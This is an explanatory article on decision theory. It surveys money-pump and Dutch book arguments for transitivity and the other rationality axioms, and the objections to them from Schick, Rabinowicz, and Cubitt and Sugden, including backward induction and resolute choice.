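# Schick, Cubitt and Sugden: Objections to Money-Pump Arguments for Rationality

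## What a money-pump argument is and what it is meant to prove

In decision theory, a money-pump argument is meant to show that certain preferences are irrational by describing a series of offers that would lead a person with those preferences to pay for something they could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists have used such arguments to defend the standard requirements on rational preference, above all the requirement that preferences not run in a circle. The philosopher Frederic Schick, in 1986, and the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, in 2001, denied that the arguments establish any of these requirements.

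Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) published the first example of a money pump in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book defending the method. A dean has three contracts for a candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because the higher rank outweighs $500 of salary, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But the $1,000 difference in salary between A and C outweighs the difference in rank, so the candidate prefers C to A.

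The candidate starts with an offer of contract A. The dean offers to replace it with C for $20, and the candidate pays. The candidate then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and $20 more to swap B for A. The candidate now has the same contract as at the start but is $60 poorer, and the dean is about to offer C again.

In the 1955 version, a cynical department head charges a "Mr. S." $25 for each of two job swaps, and the story ends as the department head offers a third. Davidson and colleagues' main argument, however, was that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally. They proposed that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other, but whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show Mr. S. paying for what he could have kept for free. The term "money pump" appeared ten years later.

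### The vocabulary of preference

Decision theorists can define most of what they need from the relation "at least as preferred as". An agent strictly prefers option X to option Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. The agent is indifferent between X and Y if each is at least as preferred as the other, and has a preferential gap between them if neither is.

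An agent who is indifferent between two options and an agent who has a preferential gap between them both prefer neither option, but a small change to one option can affect them differently. A souring of an option A, written A−, is an option just like A but certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, such as having less money. Suppose someone is choosing between an apple and an orange. If they are indifferent, charging a penny for the apple makes them prefer the orange, but if they have a preferential gap, they may still be unable to rank the orange against the apple minus a penny. Gustafsson stipulates that preferential gaps are insensitive to some sourings, because otherwise the distinction would make no practical difference.

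Completeness requires that, of any two options, at least one is at least as preferred as the other, which rules out preferential gaps. Transitivity requires an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, to rank X at least as high as Z too.

The candidate in the dean's office has cyclic preferences: A over B, B over C, and C over A. These violate transitivity, which requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. The candidate instead strictly prefers C to A. Preferences can also be intransitive without a cycle of strict preference. For example, someone might be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but still prefer A to C. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference, so even if it succeeds, it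 does not fully defend transitivity.

A person can have cyclic preferences without being confused. Suppose a coffee drinker can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not the difference that a single lump makes. The drinker prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same and the sweeter cup when they taste different, and so prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Or suppose someone compares three options on three criteria and prefers whichever of a pair is better on at least two. If the criteria rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each rule looks sensible enough when applied to one pair at a time, so a defender of transitivity needs an argument.

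Some apparent cycles disappear when the options are described more precisely. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. His reason is that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome. Staying at home is therefore two options, one for each alternative, and his preferences do not form a cycle. This remedy needs a limit, because if any difference in circumstances could count as a difference between options, nobody could violate transitivity and the requirement would be empty. Gustafsson sets the limit by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

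### Expected utility theory and Dutch books

The larger prize in this debate is expected utility theory, the theory that rational preferences rank options by the probability-weighted average of a numerical utility. Let u(o) be the utility of a final outcome o, and let p_X(o) be the probability of that outcome under option X. Then X is at least as preferred as Y if and only if

Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

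where each sum runs over all possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the idea with holidays. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If a traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over lotteries take this form exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of some third option leaves their ranking unchanged. Continuity requires that if one option ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the middle option.

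This theorem shows only what follows for people who obey the axioms. Money-pump arguments are one way of trying to show that people should obey them. Gustafsson offers such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes both, and his argument for continuity assumes the other three axioms. A successful objection to his argument for completeness therefore also weakens the other arguments.

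A Dutch book is the counterpart of a money pump for degrees of belief. It is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent at its price, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Suppose two horses run in the same race and only one can win. An agent considers 40 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the first horse wins, and 40 cents fair for the same bet on the second, but only 60 cents fair for a bet that pays $1 if either wins. A bookmaker sells the agent the two separate bets for 80 cents and buys the combined bet from the agent for 60 cents. The agent is then 20 cents down, whatever the result of the race. If one of these horses wins, the agent collects $1 on one bet and pays out $1 on another, and if neither wins, no bet pays out.

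The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* presents the general theorem that whenever an agent's betting prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. The usual conclusion is that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey those axioms. A converse theorem shows that, for suitably restricted bets, no such set exists if the agent obeys the axioms. Without it, there would be little point in advising agents to obey them.

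### From preferring to paying

The candidate could foil the dean by preferring C to A but refusing to pay even a cent to trade A for C. Gustafsson rules this out with a principle he calls unidimensional continuity of preference. If an agent prefers X to Y, then there is some souring X− such that the agent prefers X to X− and still prefers X− to Y. So anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would still prefer it after paying a small enough amount for it.

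The argument needs only one payment. The dean could have made the first two swaps for free and charged one cent for the third. The candidate, who started with A, would then have ended with A−, the full professorship minus a cent. The $60 only makes the story more vivid. Someone who does not care about money does nothing irrational in losing it, so for such a person the argument must involve losing something else, such as time or comfort.

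If an agent cares only about things that come in indivisible units, like whole cents, a preference worth less than one cent to them seems to have no price. Gustafsson replies that the exploiter can instead charge the agent a small probability of losing a cent. The exploiter then collects only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

### Knowing the offers in advance

A more serious weakness in the story of the dean is that when the candidate pays for the first swap, he has no sign that two more are coming. A person who loses money to someone with better information is unlucky or ill-informed, but not necessarily irrational. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole series of offers from the beginning, and concedes that the standard version of the argument, which lacks this condition, is not very convincing.

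Preferences must also stay fixed throughout the trades. Several critics have objected that people may revise their preferences once they see where the trades are leading. Gustafsson accepts that they may, but doesn't think this matters, because the argument succeeds if people can avoid becoming money pumps only by giving up their cyclic preferences.

An agent who knows what is coming still has to decide how to use that knowledge. One approach is myopic choice, in which the agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one they would ever make. The candidate in the dean's office does this. Another is backward induction, also called sophisticated choice, in which the agent first predicts their later choices and then uses those predictions to choose now.

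The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference that foresight makes through Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens. Most of all, Ulysses would like to sail past unbound, hear the song and continue home. Second best is to get home tied to the mast, with some humiliation, and worst is to stay on the island for ever. Ulysses works backwards from the island. Once he hears the song, he will want to stay, so sailing unbound in fact means staying. The real choice at the outset is between the mast and the island, and Ulysses asks the crew to tie him up. (His preferences change along the way, as those of the agents in a money-pump argument do not, but the method of reasoning is the same.)

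Backward induction relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a point of choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. On this principle, options the agent has already given up are irrelevant, like sunk costs, and having made a plan earlier is not in itself a reason to follow it. Those who favour resolute choice think an agent should keep to an earlier plan even where she would now prefer to depart from it, so they generally have to reject separability. Their difficulty is to explain why an agent should act against a preference that, by assumption, already takes everything into account.

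### The premises

With these terms in place, the argument against cyclic preferences runs as follows.

1. In some possible situation, an agent who has cyclic preferences, is otherwise rational and knows all the offers in advance would end up with A− when refusing every offer would have left the agent with A.
2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
3. If having certain preferences forces an agent to do something irrational in any possible situation, then those preferences are irrational in every situation.
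4. Therefore, cyclic preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson calls premise 2 the principle of unexploitability and states it more narrowly than the slogan. It applies to an agent who prefers X to its souring X−, knows the decision problem, and has two plans available. One plan leads to X and is the only plan that amounts to walking away from all of the exploiter's offers. The other leads to X−. According to the principle, a rational agent does not follow the plan that leads to X−. Gustafsson rejects a broader principle without the walking-away condition, on which it is always irrational to end with a worse version of something one could have had by some route, because it would condemn clearly rational preferences in some cases with infinitely many trades. Exploitation here means ending with a worse version of what one could have kept by refusing every offer, having known all the offers in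 advance.

The basic idea has changed little since. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use it against people who treat unknown odds differently from known ones. They argue that such people will part with something they could have held on to at no cost, and get nothing in return.

The argument depends heavily on premise 3, the principle of preferential invulnerability. Gustafsson defends it on the grounds that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether a person is rational should not depend on which situation they happen to be in. It follows that the rarity of scheming deans is no objection. Levy cites the philosopher David Lewis making the same point about Dutch books. Lewis observed that there are few sneaky bookmakers and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business, but he thought vulnerability to a Dutch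 book matters because it reveals two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

The conclusion is therefore a claim about rationality rather than practical advice. Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm. Someone with cyclic preferences who never meets an exploiter may live as well as anyone else, but still counts as irrational. A reader who thinks that preferences are irrational only if they serve people badly in the situations they actually face has no reason to accept premise 3, so the argument will not convince them.

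If exploitation is only a symptom of irrationality, it might seem better to argue for the irrationality directly. Gustafsson tried this in 2013, with an argument close to the original complaint about Mr. S. The agent is offered a single choice among A, B and C, with no trades, and whatever they pick, there is another option they prefer. Levy replies that preferences between pairs do not settle what a person prefers when all three options are available. Someone can prefer C to A when those are the only two, yet be content with A when B is available as well. Levy concludes that the argument fails with or without the trades. But the version with trades has the advantage of requiring no view about how to choose among three options in a cycle. It relies only on the agent's preference for A over A−, which nobody in the debate disputes.

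Mongin divides the classic argument into two steps, the first from cyclic preferences to exploitation and the second from exploitation to irrationality, and notes that critics have disputed both. Schick denies that someone who accepts each trade must accept the whole series, while Cubitt and Sugden deny that someone who is immune to exploitation must have consistent preferences.

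## Schick: a series of trades need not be worth the sum of its parts

The candidate in the dean's office pays $20 for each of three swaps because he thinks each swap, by itself, is worth at least $20. He need not think the three together are worth $60. Together they leave him with the contract he started with, so he may well think the whole series is worth nothing. In "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986), Schick argues that money-pump and Dutch book arguments both rely on an assumption about how the values of separate deals combine, and that a rational person can reject it.

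### Value independence

Let v(A) be the value an agent places on deal A alone, and v(A&B) the value they place on deals A and B together. Schick defines the incremental value of A given B as

v(A/B) = v(A&B) − v(B),

which is how much A adds for someone who already has B. Deal A is independent of B in value if v(A/B) = v(A), so that having B makes no difference to what A is worth. Substituting the definition gives v(A&B) − v(B) = v(A), and therefore v(A&B) = v(A) + v(B). The same steps work in reverse, so value independence is equivalent to additivity, the assumption that a set of deals is worth the sum of what each deal is worth alone.

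The values of ordinary goods are often not additive. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, points out that a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and a fork are more useful than two knives.

Schick's point is easiest to see in a Dutch book. As before, only one of two horses can win, but the stakes are now $10. Let h be the proposition that the first horse wins and k that the second does. The agent's probabilities are p(h) = 0.4, p(k) = 0.4 and p(h or k) = 0.6, although the axioms require the last to be 0.8. At these probabilities the agent buys a bet on h for $4, buys a bet on k for $4, and sells a bet on "h or k" for $6. The package costs them 4 + 4 − 6 = $2. As with the smaller bets earlier, winnings and payouts cancel, so the package returns nothing in every case.

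An agent who can do this sum will value the package at zero and refuse to pay $2 for it, even if they find each of the three prices fair. The separate values of $4, $4 and −$6 add up to $2, but the bet on k is worth less to someone who already holds the bet on h. Together the two bets pay $10 if either horse wins, just as the combined bet does. The agent values the combined bet at $6, so the incremental value of the bet on k is only $2. An agent who priced the bets this way would pay $4, then pay $2, then receive $6, and would come out even. In any series of deals, the incremental values add up to the value of the package: v(A) + v(B/A) + v(C/A&B) = v(A&B&C).

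Brian Skyrms suggested that anyone open to a Dutch book must be logically confused, because they value the same arrangement differently when it is presented as three fair bets and when it is presented as one certain loss. Rabinowicz agrees with Schick that valuing a whole differently from the sum of its parts is not a mistake in logic. Small bets do not complement each other as knives and forks do, and Rabinowicz claims only that it is not obvious that their values must add up. But a defender of the Dutch book argument cannot assume that they do. Bets on h and k together pay exactly what a bet on h or k pays, so requiring their values to add up amounts to requiring that p(h) + p(k) equal p(h or k), which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

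Schick applies the same reasoning to trades made one after another. Before the third swap, the candidate can notice that he has already paid twice and is about to pay again for the contract he first held, and stop. Given the first two swaps, the third is worth less to him than it would be alone. But where he ends up depends on when he notices. If he stops after one swap, he has the assistant professorship, which he prefers to his original contract. After two, he is $40 poorer and has the associate professorship, which he likes less than his original contract.

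Schick concludes that when a series of individually acceptable deals would lose an agent money, either the agent's preferences are incoherent or their values are not independent. The loss does not show which, and there is nothing irrational about values that are not independent. Schick still calls intransitive preferences, including cyclic ones, incoherent, though not because anyone could exploit them. He does accept intransitive indifference. For example, someone may be indifferent between cups of coffee that differ by one lump of sugar but not between cups that differ by two.

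### Deciding piecemeal

Rabinowicz accepts what Schick says about value and draws a more general conclusion. Someone who reasons correctly and prefers being better off can be exploited through a series of offers only if they are what Rabinowicz calls disunified, meaning that they decide on each offer separately instead of making one choice about the whole set. Anyone who considered the whole set would see that refusing every offer is better than accepting every offer.

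Rabinowicz concludes that money-pump and Dutch book arguments support only conditional advice. People who will decide on offers one at a time should not have cyclic preferences, which make piecemeal decisions costly. This advice has more force when the offers come at different times. An agent offered several bets at once can consider each alone only by artificially ignoring the others. When offers are spread over months or years, people often cannot commit themselves in advance, and they leave later decisions for later. Rabinowicz therefore finds the classic Dutch books, in which all the bets come at once, considerably less compelling than money pumps.

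This does not mean he thinks cyclic preferences are acceptable. Rabinowicz's position in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* is close to Schick's. Rabinowicz regards transitivity as a strong candidate for a requirement of rationality, but one that needs some other defence.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz gives an example of exploitation without irrationality. A married couple own everything in common, and each can trade without asking the other. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. The couple start with A. An exploiter charges the wife to swap A for C, then the husband to swap C for B, then the wife to swap B for A. The couple end up with A again but less money, though neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz argues that the decisions one person makes at different times can likewise each be rational and still add up to a loss.

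A weakness of the comparison is that the spouses disagree, whereas the victim of a money pump has the same preferences throughout. Gustafsson makes this point against a similar defence based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players with opposed preferences both end up worse off than if they had co-operated. If a person's earlier and later selves share all their preferences and know what the others have chosen, they should have no difficulty co-ordinating.

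### Looking ahead

An agent who knows the offers in advance can consider them all before making any trade. Schick writes, "Seeing what is in store for him, he may well reject the offer." Backward induction makes this reasoning precise.

In the standard pump, the agent starts with A and can swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A−. The offers end if the agent refuses one. At the third offer, the agent would take A−, which they prefer to B. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it leaves them with C, which they prefer, so they would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, which they prefer to A, so they accept. The agent makes one free trade and has not paid for anything they could have kept.

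Rabinowicz shows that this holds for any number of options and rounds, as long as a refusal ends the offers. Someone who correctly predicts where the first trade will lead accepts that trade only if they prefer the final outcome to what they already have.

He had defended the foresight objection himself in 1995, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a pump that foresight does not stop. A persistent exploiter makes the same three offers, but repeats any refused offer at the next stage. There are always three stages. Making no trades leaves the agent with A, one trade gives C, two give B, and three give A−. At the last stage the agent always accepts, because each trade brings something they prefer. Knowing this, they also accept at the second stage, since refusing would only mean making one trade fewer. For the same reason, the choice at the first stage is in effect between three trades and two,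 or A− and B. The agent prefers A− to B, so they make all three trades and end up paying for A, which they could have kept for free.

This reasoning requires the agent to trust their own future rationality even after choosing irrationally. If refusing the first offer is irrational, an agent who has just refused it has some reason to doubt that they will choose well next time. Such doubts can change the result, as Gustafsson shows with an agent who expects to end up with B if they refuse the first offer. If they accept it, they expect to refuse later offers irrationally and end up with C. They prefer B to C, so they refuse the first offer. Their expectation is consistent because they predict irrational refusals only after an irrational acceptance.

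Rabinowicz thought that in a short series an agent could dismiss one lapse as an isolated mistake. Tom Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that a single lapse would shake some agents' confidence, and that two in a row would look like a disposition. His pump does not use backward induction. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she has. An ice-cream seller offers her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and some money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Accepting each offer gets her something she prefers, whatever she does about the other two. She accepts all three, and again has one pint of each flavour but less money.

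Dougherty's money pump works only if Jones's preferences between flavours stay the same whatever else she has in the freezer. He admits that it does not work against someone whose preferences form a cycle for single pints but not for larger collections. Dougherty's condition is weaker than additivity, but it is a restriction of the same kind. Someone who agrees with Schick that the worth of a deal depends on what comes with it has no reason to accept the condition.

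Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes a series of offers in which the reasoning does not require agents to keep trusting their own future rationality after an irrational choice. The agent can swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A+, which is A plus a little money. They prefer A to B, B to C, and C even to A+. They would therefore refuse the last swap and, expecting this, would also refuse the second and the first. They keep A and miss a certain gain, but they do not pay for what they already have. Rabinowicz believed at the time that real exploitation would require the stronger assumption that agents keep this trust.

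### Paying first

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), Gustafsson and Rabinowicz showed that it does not. In their Upfront Money Pump, the agent starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the dealings. The first offer is to swap A for A−, which means giving money away. If the agent refuses, the second offer is to swap A for B, and if they refuse that too, the third is to swap A for C. Working backwards from the last offer, the agent chooses as follows.

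| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A for C | C | A | C, preferred to A |
| Second: A for B | B | C, by taking the third offer | B, preferred to C |
| First: A for A− | A− | B, by taking the second offer | A−, preferred to B |

So the agent pays at once, although refusing all three offers would have left them with A.

The argument need only assume that agents stay rational, and trust themselves to do so, as long as they have made no irrational choice. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. The agent would then still trust themselves to be rational when they faced the second offer. If refusing that offer were rational too, they would expect to take C at the third. But they prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer is irrational, and they would take B. The agent can foresee this at the first offer, and they prefer A− to B,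 so refusing the first offer is irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

The loss can be large. Suppose the agent would keep each preference in the cycle even if the preferred option left them one cent poorer, however much they had already lost. On that assumption, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a chain of about a hundred million offers in which the agent accepts the first offer and pays just over $1,000,000 to keep A.

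In January 2026, Elga and Gustafsson used an upfront payment of this kind against ambiguity-averse people, again without assuming that agents trust themselves after an irrational choice. They note that the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability still need answers.

Looking back is no help in the Upfront Money Pump. When the agent pays, they have not yet traded anything, so there is no drift to notice. Nor does the pump rely on value independence, because the agent accepts only one deal and there are no separate values to add up. Schick's original objection therefore does not apply to it. Rabinowicz's condition still does: someone who could settle their answers to all three offers at the outset would have no reason to choose A−. (Resolute choice is one way of doing this.)

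The philosopher Isaac Levi doubted that the agent in the pump with repeated offers could have kept A. He argued that at the start the agent can only predict their later choices, so they cannot choose to refuse every offer. Levi compared the loss to a tax on cyclic preferences, and thought that rationality does not require anyone to change their preferences to avoid a tax. Rabinowicz replied that an agent might be able to settle the whole sequence at the outset but never do so. Levi answered that such an agent is irrational simply for ignoring some of their options, so the fault lies in deciding piecemeal and not in the cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since nobody considers every option they have.

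Gustafsson answers the doubt about availability more directly. He grants that taking A− at the first offer is rational given the agent's preferences, but says he is criticizing the preferences themselves. The only reason the agent cannot count on keeping A is that they would later want to swap it, because their preferences are cyclic.

### Whether A− is the same outcome when A was available

Another defence in Schick's paper does apply to the Upfront Money Pump. An agent might prefer A− to B in general but still prefer B to A−-when-A-was-available, because paying for A when one could have had it for free might seem worse than just having A and a little less money. An agent who feels this way refuses the first offer, takes B at the second, and pays nothing.

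Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if rationality does not require indifference between them, and this limit applies here as it does to Maurice's holidays. One might object that the rule contradicts itself. If rationality requires indifference between coffees that taste the same, then coffee with one lump of sugar is the same outcome as coffee with two, and two lumps the same as three, but one is not the same as three. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one tastes different from three, while two taste the same as three.

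Under this rule, the question is whether it is rational to care, for its own sake, that A was available. Gustafsson argues that it is not. In the standard pump, the agent has already given up A by the time they choose between A− and B. That loss is a sunk cost, so it should not affect which of the two they now prefer. He acknowledges that limiting what people may rationally care about goes beyond a purely formal theory of preference.

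The argument is harder to make for the Upfront Money Pump, because the agent still has A when they consider the first offer. Gustafsson says that they should treat A as a future sunk cost, since they can predict that they will swap it for B if they refuse to pay. But his principle of unexploitability rules out paying for A− precisely because A is still available at that point. A defender of cyclic preferences can reasonably say that if A is available enough for the payment to count as exploitation, it is available enough for the agent to mind paying. Gustafsson can respond that the agent's own preferences put A out of reach, but this does not explain why it would be irrational to mind.

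The defence also has a drawback for the agent. By refusing to pay for A, they keep their money and avoid exploitation, but they still accept the second offer and so end up with B. They started with A, which they prefer to B, and could have kept it.

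## Cubitt and Sugden: inconsistent choices that cannot be exploited

Cyclic preferences need not lead to exploitation if the agent minds paying for what they already have. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, showed that people can choose in thoroughly inconsistent ways and still be safe from money pumps.

Cubitt and Sugden thought the debate had remained unresolved partly because it lacked a suitable analytical framework, so they built one. Their framework deals with behaviour and formally defines what makes it invulnerable to money pumps. Invulnerability alone is a weak demand, because someone who turns down every trade meets it, whatever their preferences, but misses every chance to improve their position. Cubitt and Sugden also formulate a requirement of maximal opportunism. As the name suggests, agents must take the gains that trading offers, so refusing every trade would presumably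 violate it.

Cubitt and Sugden then prove that behaviour can be both invulnerable and maximally opportunist while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. This directly challenges the step from inconsistency to exploitation. If an agent can be inconsistent, seize opportunities and still never fall into a money pump, the wish to avoid money pumps gives them no reason to become consistent.

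Cubitt and Sugden also present two conditions that restore consistency when combined with maximal opportunism. The three together imply that the agent has a choice function that satisfies the sure-thing principle and that an ordering rationalises. A choice function assigns to each set of options the ones the agent would choose from it. An ordering rationalises the function if it is a complete and transitive ranking and the agent always chooses from the highest-ranked options available. No ordering rationalises the choices of someone who would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

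The sure-thing principle, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, is about uncertainty. Suppose an agent likes one gamble at least as much as another both if some event happens and if it does not, and strictly prefers the first gamble in one of these cases. Then, as Gustafsson states the principle, the agent should prefer the first gamble overall, provided that case has some chance of occurring.

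Many people violate the sure-thing principle in an example named after Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains red, black and yellow balls. A third of them are red, but nobody knows how the rest divide between black and yellow. Offered $100 for a correct guess about the next ball drawn, many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, the two bets in each pair pay the same. If it is not yellow, each pair is a choice between betting on red and betting on black. Someone who prefers red in that case and follows the principle should therefore choose the bet that includes red both times.

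The two results imply that anyone who is inconsistent but maximally opportunist must break at least one of the two extra conditions. Since such a person can still be invulnerable, a defender of consistency cannot justify both conditions just by pointing to the danger of money pumps.

### A rule that looks back

An agent can keep cyclic preferences and avoid paying for them by following a simple rule. The rule is an illustration and does not come from Cubitt and Sugden. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They accept any swap for something they prefer, unless it would leave them with a souring of something they have already held.

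The rule fully protects the agent as long as the exploiter offers only swaps that involve no chance. To start with A and end with A−, the agent would have to accept a swap that gives them A−, which the rule forbids.

Where the agent ends up depends on whether they also look ahead.

| | Deciding one offer at a time | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pump | B | A |
| Upfront Money Pump | C | B |

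In the standard pump, an agent who decides one offer at a time swaps A for C and C for B, then refuses A− and keeps B. An agent who looks ahead knows that after the first swap they would trade C for B and then refuse A−. The first swap would therefore leave them with B, and since they prefer A to B, they make no trades.

The Upfront Money Pump offers the agent A−, then B, then C, each in exchange for A. Under the rule, the agent refuses A−. If they decide one offer at a time, they also refuse B, because they prefer A to B, and then accept C. If they look ahead, they see that refusing B would lead to C, so they accept B.

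The agent pays nothing in any of the four cases, but the rule can leave them with an option they like less than one they could have had. Without the rule, an agent who looks ahead would get C in the standard pump, which they prefer to A. In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent who follows the rule refuses A− even though they prefer it to B and know that refusing it will lead to B. A rule this cautious may well fall short of maximal opportunism.

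Gustafsson discusses a policy with a similar effect, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed calls self-regulation, and notes that Cubitt and Sugden suggest something like it. A self-regulating agent looks ahead and avoids, if they can, any option that might lead through rational choices to a result they would not have picked from all the possible results at once.

Someone with cyclic preferences prefers another option to whichever one they pick, so they need a rule for choosing among more than two. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option only if the agent prefers some single alternative both to that option and to everything they like less than that option. In the Upfront Money Pump, this rule excludes A− but not A, B or C. The agent prefers A to A− and to B, which is the only option they like less than A−. So a self-regulating agent refuses A− and ends up with B.

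Gustafsson also gives a money pump for self-regulating agents. Suppose the agent holds a lottery ticket with equal chances of A, B and C, and would still have each of their preferences if the preferred option cost two cents. The exploiter first offers to replace the ticket with an identical one for a cent. If the agent refuses, the draw takes place and the exploiter offers one swap for two cents. Depending on what they drew, the agent can swap A for C, B for A, or C for B.

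The agent would accept any of these swaps. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to equal chances of A, B and C, minus two cents, so it seems better to pay one cent now. Self-regulation does not forbid this. The agent would have chosen neither result if they could have kept the original ticket, but they can expect only these two results.

The illustrative rule does worse here. It forbids the one-cent swap, because the agent has already held the ticket, but it allows the two-cent swap after the draw, because someone who has drawn A has never held C. The agent ends up with the same chances as at the start and two cents less. Yet whatever they drew, they have exchanged it for something they prefer. Gustafsson observes that cyclic preferences make two plausible principles conflict. The original ticket is better if one compares the chances of each prize, but the final holding is better if one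 compares the two holdings draw by draw.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent can close this gap by deciding at the outset to refuse every offer and then doing so. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but does not think rationality requires people to be resolute. Gustafsson goes further and argues that resolute choice does not rescue cyclic preferences at all. He is responding to philosophers such as Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, not directly to Cubitt and Sugden, but his argument is relevant to any policy that lets an agent's history or earlier plans override a present preference.

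Suppose an agent in the Upfront Money Pump has planned to keep A. At the third offer they can have C, which they prefer. If they refuse, they act against a preference that already takes everything into account, which Gustafsson considers irrational.

Gauthier defends the plan on the grounds that it serves the agent's ends, since it lets them keep A for free when they would otherwise have paid for it. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. By the third offer, the chance to pay for A has passed, and the agent's choice is between keeping A and getting C.

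The agent might instead revise their preferences when they adopt the plan, so that they prefer A to everything else on offer. But avoiding the pump this way means giving up the cycle, which Gustafsson counts as a victory for money-pump arguments.

He adds that revising one's preferences is an extra option that was not in the original problem. If it is available, the exploiter can attach a cost to it high enough that the agent would rather not revise, and the agent is then back in the original pump. The same reply applies to an agent who makes it impossible to depart from the plan, as Ulysses does by having himself tied to the mast. Merely making a plan usually leaves the agent able to depart from it.

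The agent might instead care about sticking to plans, so that keeping A as planned is better than getting C by breaking the plan. Gustafsson sees no reason to care about this for its own sake. The agent already preferred C to A when they made the plan. They planned to refuse C only to avoid paying for A, which is no longer a risk by the third offer.

A more modest kind of resoluteness is to follow a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. This does not help in the Upfront Money Pump, because the agent prefers C to A. It matters more for agents with preferential gaps, who can often keep to a plan without going against any preference.

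### The dispute over separability

Gustafsson's case against resolute choice relies on decision-tree separability. If only A and C matter at the third offer, an agent who prefers C should take C. But defenders of resolute choice, or of a backward-looking rule, think the agent's history and plans matter too. Anyone who says that the plan no longer gives the agent a reason, because the danger has passed, is assuming separability, which is what the two sides disagree about.

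The online forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a related complaint. Strictly, separability allows agents to remember anything, including that they once held A. The principle only implies that having held A cannot affect which of the remaining options it is rational to choose.

Part of the disagreement is about what a preference is. If preferring A− to B means being disposed to choose A− when nothing else is at stake, then someone can have this preference and still sensibly refuse A− in the middle of a series of offers. Gustafsson uses the word in a stronger sense, for a ranking that already includes everything the agent cares about. In that sense, an agent who knowingly gives up A− for B either acts irrationally or does not really prefer A− in this situation. Cubitt and Sugden's results cannot settle which sense is right, because they concern only behaviour.

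Ahmed argues that self-regulating agents with cyclic preferences at least avoid exploitation in the Upfront Money Pump, even if backward induction shows them to be irrational. Gustafsson replies that this is beside the point, because he is asking whether their preferences are rational. The reply is fair, but it changes how the argument works. An agent who refuses A− has not paid for anything they could have kept for free. The charge is now that they faced a dilemma, because paying for A is irrational and so is refusing, which violates backward induction. If separability is false, refusing need not be irrational, and there is no dilemma.

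The philosopher Johanna Thoma has given the defender's side a more precise form, which Gustafsson discusses. One view of rationality is that at each moment people should do as well as they can by their preferences over what is still open to them. This supports backward induction. Another is that they should do as well as they can by their preferences over what was open at the start, which supports following the best initial plan. Thoma argues that neither view supports both backward induction and the requirement to follow the best initial plan. (This requirement is stronger than Gustafsson's principle of unexploitability.)

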